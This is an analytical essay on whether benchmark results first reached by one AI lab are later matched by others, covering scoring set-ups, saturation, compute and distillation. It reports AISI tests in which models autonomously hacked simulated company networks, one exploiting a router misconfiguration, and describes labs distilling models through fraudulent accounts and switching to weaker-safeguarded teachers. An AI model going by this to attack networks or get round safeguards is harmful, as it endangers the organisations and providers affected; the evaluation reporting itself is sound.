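# Whether a Benchmark Result First Reached by One AI Lab Is Later Reached by the Others

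## The question and the terms it needs

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI language models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest hacking test AISI had built. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), while an older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI expects to test models from other companies later. Will those models succeed too, and if so, which ones and how soon?

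When an AI model is the first to do well on a hard benchmark, people ask whether other labs' models will later do as well. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A lab here is any organisation that trains its own large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The first result on a benchmark is the earliest known run in which any model reaches a given score or completes a given task. Another lab matches that result when one of its own models does the same.

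Forecasters often assume that other labs will match a new result, and official advice already relies on this assumption. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by predicting that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, will likely have comparable hacking ability during 2027. He reasoned that open-weight releases have trailed the frontier (the best performance of any model at a given date) by four to six months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). His prediction may well be right, but inferring a future match from a past delay is a large step, and it is easier to judge once it is clear what a score is and exactly what the prediction claims.

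### How a score comes about

A score describes the whole set-up, not just the model. For Zero Energy, AISI gave each model a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. The model had to recover the scrambled password of the research department's systems administrator, and its instructions contained only that objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

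Every model takes a test through a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions it works with (some evaluators say "scaffold"). Changing the harness can move a score by more than the gap between two competing models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found that changing only the harness shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect is much smaller on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the standard error of a single run is about three points, so that spread could be chance.

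No choice of harness is neutral. Using one plain harness for all models makes the comparison fair but may hold some of them back, while fitting a harness to each model can bring out more of its ability but makes the comparison less fair. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, now publishes both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the plain harness and 99.9% with the fitted one.

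A result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of short hacking tasks, each capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the cap low so that old and new models stay comparable. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when the cap was removed it also solved the sixth every time. Failure under a low token cap is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

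The number of attempts matters in a similar way. Some benchmarks report the average success rate, and others report pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. A model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has an average success rate of 10% but an expected pass@10 of about 65%, since the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Comparing one lab's pass@10 with another lab's average would therefore show a gap even if their models performed equally well.

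Finally, labs publish scores for their own models, and outsiders such as AISI and Epoch AI run their own tests. Public collections often mix the two. Epoch AI combines its own runs, which use consistent settings, with results from official leaderboards and primary sources. A lab's own figure is not necessarily inflated. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found that the labs' figures agreed with independent runs. But scores can differ widely when the lab and the outsider use different set-ups. OpenAI measured 38.3% for its GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, while the official run gave 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* traces the gap to what each harness let the model remember between moves. Whether another lab has matched a result can therefore depend on which score is used.

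### Four claims that are easy to run together

"If one model can do it, they all will" contains at least four different claims:

1. Some AI model can do the task.
2. At least one other lab will match the first result.
3. Every leading lab will match it.
4. The models that match it will have the same ability, and not only the same score.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next, and each fails in its own way.

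The claim that some AI can do the task rests on the first result, so it loses its support if that result is spurious, perhaps because the answers were in the model's training data or the scoring program had a fault. In a milder case, a mistake in the set-up of Zero Energy's router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models did defeat the network, but it was easier than the one AISI meant to build, and nobody has yet shown that a model can defeat the intended version.

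Refuting the claim that at least one other lab will match the result requires a deadline that passes without a match, in tests fair enough to have detected one. The claim held for an earlier AISI test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April 2026. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed it.

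That second success is much weaker evidence about every leading lab. A claim that all of them will match the result is false if even one has not done so by the deadline. Confirming the claim also takes far more testing, because a lab whose model is untested counts neither for nor against it. Counting models instead of labs hides this problem. By the summer of 2026, four publicly available closed models (ones whose parameters their makers keep private) had completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but four models can come from two labs.

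The claim about ability has to be checked with a new test of the same skill, one that neither lab could have prepared for. If two models tie on the old test but score differently on the new one, the earlier tie did not reflect equal ability. A test of a different skill is less decisive. For example, AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, whereas CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written itself and kept out of training data. CAISI's result refutes the idea that the two models are equally able in general, but it leaves open whether they are equally good at hacking.

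All of these predictions need a date. Someone who says that other labs will "eventually" match a result can answer every failure with "not yet", so hardly any observation could count against the prediction. Haigh's forecast is better because it names a year, 2027. To check it, though, we would need a scoring rule for "comparable", such as success in at least half of ten Zero Energy runs with a fixed token limit. And because he said "likely", a single miss would not prove him wrong, since we can only judge such forecasts over many cases.

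### What one success proves

People often call a first result an existence proof. The phrase comes from mathematics, where the most direct way to prove that something exists is to produce an example. In ordinary use, it means a single success that people take to show that something can be done at all. The reasoning is sound for that limited claim, because one genuine success refutes "no AI can do this" no matter how many other attempts fail.

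A single success shows that a model can do a task but leaves its success rate almost unknown. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and finished 22 steps on average. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%, so these runs cannot establish which model was the better attacker. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10. Moonshot had therefore matched Anthropic if one success is enough, but not if the attack has to work on a given day.

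A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A model that fails all ten attempts may therefore be as capable as another lab's model that succeeds once in ten.

The Zero Energy runs cost a few hundred dollars each, but that is the cost of using a finished model and doesn't show what another lab would have to spend to train one as good. The result also depends on conditions that an attacker might not find elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools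 or larger budgets might have produced more. Haigh and AISI can both be right, because a first result gives a lower bound on what one model can do under stated conditions, but it doesn't show which other labs could repeat it.

### Which labs count as "all"

"Every leading lab" has a fixed meaning only if the labs are listed by name. A list written after the results are known tends to consist of the labs that kept up, because those are the labs people still call leading. The claim that all leading labs match first results is then true because of how the labs were chosen.

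AISI's comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows the effect. It covers two models that were candidates for the best open-weight model at their release. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model from just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of a different Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new. Following the better of the two suits AISI's purpose of warning defenders about the best model anyone can download, but someone who wants to know whether labs in general catch up has to count both.

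The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists selection bias among the possible reasons Chinese labs seem to be catching up so fast, because it had looked closely at only the two fastest-growing of them, "whose risky bets have worked out". It also puts Google behind the Chinese labs on one popular index. A list of leading labs from a few years ago would surely have included Google, but a list based on that index alone might now leave it out.

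So the list of labs has to be written before there are any results, along with rules for labs that merge with another, stop releasing models, or never let outsiders test their models.

### Two ways to measure a lag

scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of "Lab B is five months behind lab A." The backward-looking gap is how long ago lab A reached lab B's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long lab B will take to reach lab A's current level.

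Suppose the leader scores 50 in May and 70 in September, and the follower scores 50 in September. The backward-looking gap is four months. If the follower gains 2.5 points a month, it will take eight months to reach 70, so the forward-looking gap is eight months. Let L(t) and F(t) be the leader's and the follower's best scores at time t. The backward-looking gap b satisfies L(t − b) = F(t), and the forward-looking gap f satisfies F(t + f) = L(t). The two gaps are equal if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leader has just made a jump that the follower is slow to repeat.

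Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general ability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, looking backward. The central forward estimates for how long a Chinese model would take to match Mythos Preview, counting from its release in April, ranged from 8.6 to 11 months. The forward figures are much less reliable than the backward ones because they are extrapolated from trend lines and the score for Mythos Preview is itself an estimate.

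Haigh's forecast uses a backward-looking gap as a forward-looking one. AISI had warned against this when it published its own estimate that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability. It said the estimate did not predict whether they would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Whether Kimi K3 has since matched Mythos Preview depends on how a match is defined. Kimi K3 appeared in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones once. If one completion counts as a match, the forward-looking gap was shorter than anyone had estimated. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview, so the gap in average steps had not yet closed.

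### When a benchmark stops telling labs apart

Labs can also end up with equal scores because the benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It also provides a numerical index of saturation. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, five models that all score around 30% may be indistinguishable, but the task is far from solved, and a new kind of model could score much higher.

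The difference matters when counting matches, because a follower can equal a leader's score on a saturated benchmark even if the leader has kept improving in ways the score can no longer measure. Zero Energy already shows a little of this. Both of OpenAI's newest models solved it in every completed run, so their success rates cannot rank them, but one took nearly three times as long as the other.

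## Why other labs would or would not reproduce a first result

Other labs can reach the same result through their own work, with more chips and better methods, or by learning from the lab that got there first. Most do both, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed. Much of the dispute about catching up is over how much learning from the leader can help a lab with far less computing power.

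### More compute for everyone

The simplest reason to expect other labs to match a first result is that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Labs buy more chips every year and better algorithms get more out of each chip, so poorer labs can later afford a score that only the richest lab could afford at first. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute.

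A lab can be late to match a first result because its supply of compute has stopped growing, however hard or easy the task is. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for large overseas data-centre arrangements that give Chinese companies access to advanced American chips. Moonshot prefers to rent its computing power abroad. An unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely.

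Even if every lab's compute grows, the ratios between labs can stay the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), combined. The essay judges each catch-up mechanism by whether it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot, because a technique that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. General growth in compute fails this test. It explains why a lab with less compute eventually reaches last year's best score, but not why it would draw level with the leaders.

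Epoch AI expects the richer labs to go on innovating at least as fast as the poorer ones, and notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and labs spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs. Scarcity does push poorer labs towards efficiency, though, and a lab whose training runs are small loses less when a risky idea fails.

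### Ideas, and the news that something works

Methods spread between labs because researchers change jobs, talk to each other and publish, and a rival can sometimes work out a method from public hints. This saves the follower much of the work of discovery. The leading labs also learn from others, since they read the academic literature and can study any open model they like. They also pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American lab Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

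A lab that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would still need to train a new model, which might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which is the reverse of what one would expect if leaked ideas had spared them the trial and error.

Sometimes a first result helps other labs just by showing that it can be done. People call this the "four-minute mile" effect, after the barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and another runner broke the next month. Once one lab succeeds, others know that effort in that direction won't be wasted, and put more people and chips on it.

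The best-documented example in the Epoch AI essay is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than anything before it. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design, a single network that went from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, with an attention mechanism and a component suited to three-dimensional shapes. It did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas minimised in training) or the training tricks, because DeepMind did not publish its paper until 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

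On proteins from CASP14, a structure prediction contest, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on a measure of how well the predicted shape fits the true one, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute. A forecasting question about whether another group would soon pass 80% would have resolved yes, but the same question about 90% would have resolved no. This is a single case, and people are more likely to write up a successful replication than an abandoned one.

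When other labs match a result quickly, it is unclear whether the first lab's announcement prompted them. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. The announcement may have set them to work, or they may already have been working on the same idea. An announcement is also unlikely to prompt a lab that doesn't want the result. Some labs may prefer to compete on price than to match an expensive record.

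### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A paying customer can't see those probabilities, so rival labs train on the text the teacher writes, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A lab assembles a large set of tasks, gets the teacher to do them, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them. It then usually moves on to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts.

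*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The review found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is in mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals partly because one expensive answer can be used again and again.

When a lab hides or shortens its model's reasoning, other labs can still train on the model's outputs, but they gain less from doing so. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on answers with the reasoning written out. Some of that gain probably came from learning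 how to set out an answer at all, since the model started below 1%. On the harder MATH set, it scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% when the reasoning was included. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full text.

The size of the student model also limits how well it performs. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples (about four billion tokens). Epoch AI compares the results on three tests. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and "active parameters" are those the model uses for each token.

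| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on MATH but trailed it by 24 points on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach the same score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by several times on GPQA. There is less evidence about the savings across a broad range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most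 a sixfold saving.

In its essay, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it, and it considers copied methods even less able to close it. The available figures don't support a firmer estimate in either direction, because the savings are measured in different units (tokens, parameters, compute) and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter, comparing two otherwise identical labs, one that trains with a teacher model and one that trains without.

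The practice has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These counts don't measure how much the labs' models learned from the exchanges, and Anthropic has an interest in tracing its rivals' progress to copying. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

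Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks distillation matters less than it used to. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that its main use is to get a model started in a new field where the American labs are far ahead. The long reinforcement learning that follows needs the lab's own infrastructure and attempts by its own model. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and training on the wrong teacher's outputs can make a student worse. A student can still surpass its teacher through later training.

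Safeguards have had some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google and Meta models for the same reason. One lab's safeguards therefore do little if another lab's model is nearly as good to copy from. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent labs more than companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

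### Models that rivals cannot use

A lab can prevent distillation by not releasing a model publicly. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, publishing its scores but giving access only to selected partners. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces a comparison in which the model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering test, and the best rival scored 57.7%. The article suggests that a shortage of chips also influenced the decision to limit access. If so, access might widen once there are enough chips to serve more customers.

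Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, yet GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both later completed The Last Ones. Rivals can evidently match at least some results of a model they have never been able to query. Moonshot may still have had indirect help, since Anthropic attributes to it over 23 million exchanges with other Anthropic models between May and July.

When a lab announces a model's scores but withholds the model, rivals still learn that the result is possible and have reason to pursue it (the four-minute-mile effect). OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November, by which time others had built alternatives. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes an engineer at Nvidia who had called the work "very easily replicable". But if a lab keeps a result entirely secret, rivals have neither outputs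 to train on nor news to act on.

Such secrecy may become more common. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees at both leading American labs worry that some unreleased models are too unsafe to make public. A lab can still use a private model to help build its next one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes forbidding this until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. Without a rule like this, withholding models could slow the followers while speeding up the leader.

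### What a shared leaderboard does

Every lab can see from public rankings where it trails. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) shows that labs will not necessarily respond by working on their weak points until all the models look alike.

They treat the labs as players in a game. Each lab divides its investment among several abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and a production function turns that investment into a level of each ability. The lab wants to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can without spending too much:

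payoff = average weighted chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

The chance of winning in one ability depends on the difference between the two labs' levels, and the weights set how much each ability counts. An equilibrium is a set of investments that no lab would want to change on its own.

If all labs turn investment into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all end up the same. If they do so in similar ways, there is an equilibrium in which they end up similar, provided small differences don't cause large changes in what the labs choose to do. Labs can count as the same here if they have the same relative strengths, even if one is half as capable as another in every area.

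Labs specialise when each has a large enough advantage in a different ability. In one example, two labs can invest in two equally weighted abilities, and each lab is four times as productive in its strong ability as in its weak one. Both labs know exactly where they trail. At equilibrium, each still invests only in its strong ability, because the first unit of effort spent on the weak one would return a benefit worth only half that effort.

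Raman and colleagues then let the labs invest repeatedly and ask when the gaps close. Their Proposition 2 assumes that improvements go where the gaps are, that they are at least proportional to the gaps overall, and that the return on further investment shrinks towards zero. Under these assumptions, every gap disappears in the long run. But the returns shrink for the leader too, so the followers are catching up with a lab that has almost stopped improving.

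Proposition 3 derives the catch-up from the labs' incentives instead of assuming it. The derivation requires that every ability counts in the ranking, that costs do not rise too steeply, that a trailing lab has more room to improve the further behind it is, and that whatever the lab invests in also helps the ability where it trails. The last condition fails for the two specialised labs, because effort spent on one ability does nothing for the other. The condition about room to improve might fail for a lab that is far behind and short of chips.

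The theory leaves out copying between labs and assumes that labs look only one period ahead. The same researchers found that labs tended to improve most where they trailed in rankings based on users' votes, while some kept their particular strengths.

### Matching every score without catching up

Suppose instead that the leader never slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a possible pause in AI development by rival countries, but its model of the follower also applies to labs. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of the gap each month, so it gains less from copying as the gap narrows.

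Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Each month the follower closes a share d of the gap, but its own research is slower than the leader's by s points:

next month's gap = this month's gap + s − d × this month's gap

The gap stops changing when d × gap = s, so it settles at s/d. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.1, that is 3 points. A follower that starts 10 points behind is about 5 points behind after a year and 3.6 after two. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a 3-point gap is about 2.6 months.

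In this model, the follower reaches every level the leader has reached, but 2.6 months later, so it matches each result without ever catching up with the leader.

A sudden jump by the leader lengthens the follower's wait. If the leader gains an extra 6 points at once and then continues at its old pace, the follower needs about five and a half months to reach the leader's new level. If better safeguards against distillation weakened copying enough to halve d, the settled gap would double to 6 points, or just over five months.

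Gan's value for d is 10.6% a month, but he fitted it to an assumed lag and an assumed catch-up time, so it isn't evidence that real labs copy at that speed. If they did copy at about that speed (d = 0.1), even a follower with no research of its own would settle only ten months behind a leader moving at a steady pace. This assumes the follower can absorb a tenth of the gap each month however wide the gap becomes, and the poor results of the smallest Qwen student give some reason to doubt that.

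## How many benchmarks saturate and what that shows

A lab that always trails the leader by a few months will eventually match it on any test that has a maximum score, because the leader can't improve once it reaches the maximum. If labs keep up with one another even roughly, their scores on older benchmarks should therefore become nearly equal. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this pattern in 60 text benchmarks and found it to a high degree in 29.

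Most of the 60 benchmarks come from the labs' own publications. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other labs released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept a benchmark only if at least five reports used it, its scoring rules were clear, it contained only text, and it appeared on a reasonably current public leaderboard. They then added a few from highly cited papers and from searches for kinds of test they had too few of, such as multilingual ones. For each benchmark they recorded the top five scores and properties such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. The analysis uses 14 properties.

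### The saturation index

The index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how far the gap would move by chance if the benchmark had used different questions of the same kind:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap between them grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

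The standard error depends on the number of questions, m:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The researchers set m to the square root of the actual number of questions, n, so a test with 900 questions counts as if it had 30. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If m were equal to n, even a tiny gap on the largest ones would count as real, and the researchers didn't want those few to dominate.

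Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth best scores 90%. With m = 30, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points, R is 0.27 and S is about 0.93, which is very high saturation. With m = 900, for the same models and test, the standard error is 1.3 points, R is 1.48 and S is about 0.11, which the researchers would class as low.

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The table lists five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through. It gives the published S for each, and S recalculated from their figures with every question counted.

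| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S as published | S with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Counting every question can only lower S, so it could only reduce the total of 29. When the researchers counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, but the order from most to least saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more robust than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

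Even when all questions are counted, LiveBench and MATH-500 still cannot separate their first model from their fifth. Under an ordinary significance test, two scores differ if the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The gap is 0.6 standard errors on LiveBench and 1.4 on MATH-500, compared with about 3 to 9 on the other three benchmarks. MATH-500 gets a low S of 0.14 even though its top models are indistinguishable by this test, because an S of 0.7 requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors.

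### Ties far below the maximum

The top five models on MATH-500 all score 98% or 99%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On LiveBench, the top five all score about 79%. S is above 0.9 for both benchmarks because its formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is. LiveBench looks like stagnation, and the total of 29 includes cases like it as well as true saturation.

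These situations are very different for anyone waiting to see whether labs will match a new result. In slides for the same paper, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of how stagnation can end with a technical breakthrough. S falls sharply when one model scores far above the rest. If five models all score 30% on a 900-question test and one lab then releases a model that scores 60%, S drops from 1 to about 0.002, even with the researchers' lenient choice of m. The earlier tie showed that no model could do the task well, but it was no help in predicting how soon the other labs would match the new score.

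### Age, secrecy and who wrote the questions

Akhtar and colleagues gave 29 benchmarks an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those an S of at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% reached 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant, and because each benchmark was measured only once, it can't show that benchmarks saturate as they age. People who wrote tests five years ago were writing for weaker models and may have set easier questions. The figure for the newer benchmarks is more informative about the pace of convergence. By this measure, many tests less than two years old can't separate the top models, although some may never have been able to.

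When the researchers put all the properties into one regression, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the formula for S, which gives a longer test a lower S even if the models' scores are the same.

Benchmark designers often keep their questions secret in the hope that the benchmark will take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this works, but only four of their 60 benchmarks are private (another version of the paper counts eight). That sample is too small to show whether secrecy helps. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, at least two of four private benchmarks would saturate about a quarter of the time, and secrecy would appear to make no difference.

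Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no detectable difference to the saturation rate either. Multilingual benchmarks had a lower rate than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49.

Tests written by experts held out longer. The sample has 24 of them, and at similar ages they were less saturated than the crowdsourced tests. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated despite long use. Perhaps experts write better questions, or perhaps they just write harder ones. Expert authorship is no guarantee in any case. The researchers list both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-written, and the top five scores they give for GPQA Diamond produce an S of 0.88. (They record 564 questions for it instead of the actual 198. With their number, S would be 0.80.)

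### Five models or five labs

S compares models, but the forecasters' assumption is about labs. For MATH-500, the top five models were OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The other four labs had come within one point of the leader, which is good evidence that labs match each other's high scores on this kind of test. The top five models for GPQA Diamond also came from five different labs. But Akhtar and colleagues don't state that the top five must come from different labs, so a benchmark could also have a high S because one lab released five similar models.

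One lab can hold several of the top places on a leaderboard. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, has three of Google's Gemini models in its top five. The overlap makes little difference to S in this case: it is 0.97 for those five models and 0.95 for the best model from each of the top five labs.

S stays low as long as the leader keeps improving, even if a follower reaches each of the leader's scores a few months later, so a low S doesn't mean that labs fail to match each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, the fifth-best model was 11 points behind the best. It may well have beaten the leading score from a few months earlier, but a snapshot can't show whether it did.

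The snapshot also depends on the quality of the leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many are out of date and that different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different set-ups. Where leaderboards include the labs' own figures, those figures may also be exaggerated. Epoch AI found that labs' figures on GPQA Diamond agreed with its own runs, which suggests that large exaggerations are unlikely. But its comparison could still miss an exaggeration of a few points, which is about the gap between the top models.

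### Benchmarks that few labs take up

The way Akhtar and colleagues chose their benchmarks probably makes convergence look more common than it is. They excluded at least 130 of the 190 benchmarks in the labs' reports, either because too few reports used them or for other reasons, such as containing images. A benchmark that one lab does well on and the others ignore will rarely appear in five reports, and its first result is likely to stay unmatched. There may also be some bias in the other direction, since labs have little reason to keep reporting a test on which everyone scores 99%.

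An older and much larger survey gives some idea of how often benchmarks are neglected. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results on 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of research results, up to mid-2021. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

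Some of that neglect is only apparent, because the repository was incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that it held about a third of all record-setting results. Even so, their survey suggests that many first results go unmatched because hardly anyone tries to match them. People who forecast that labs will match a result are usually thinking of a famous benchmark, where it is much safer to assume that others will try.

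For benchmarks with a longer history, Ott and colleagues traced how the record score changed over time. They used 1,079 curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, and had a program sort them by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
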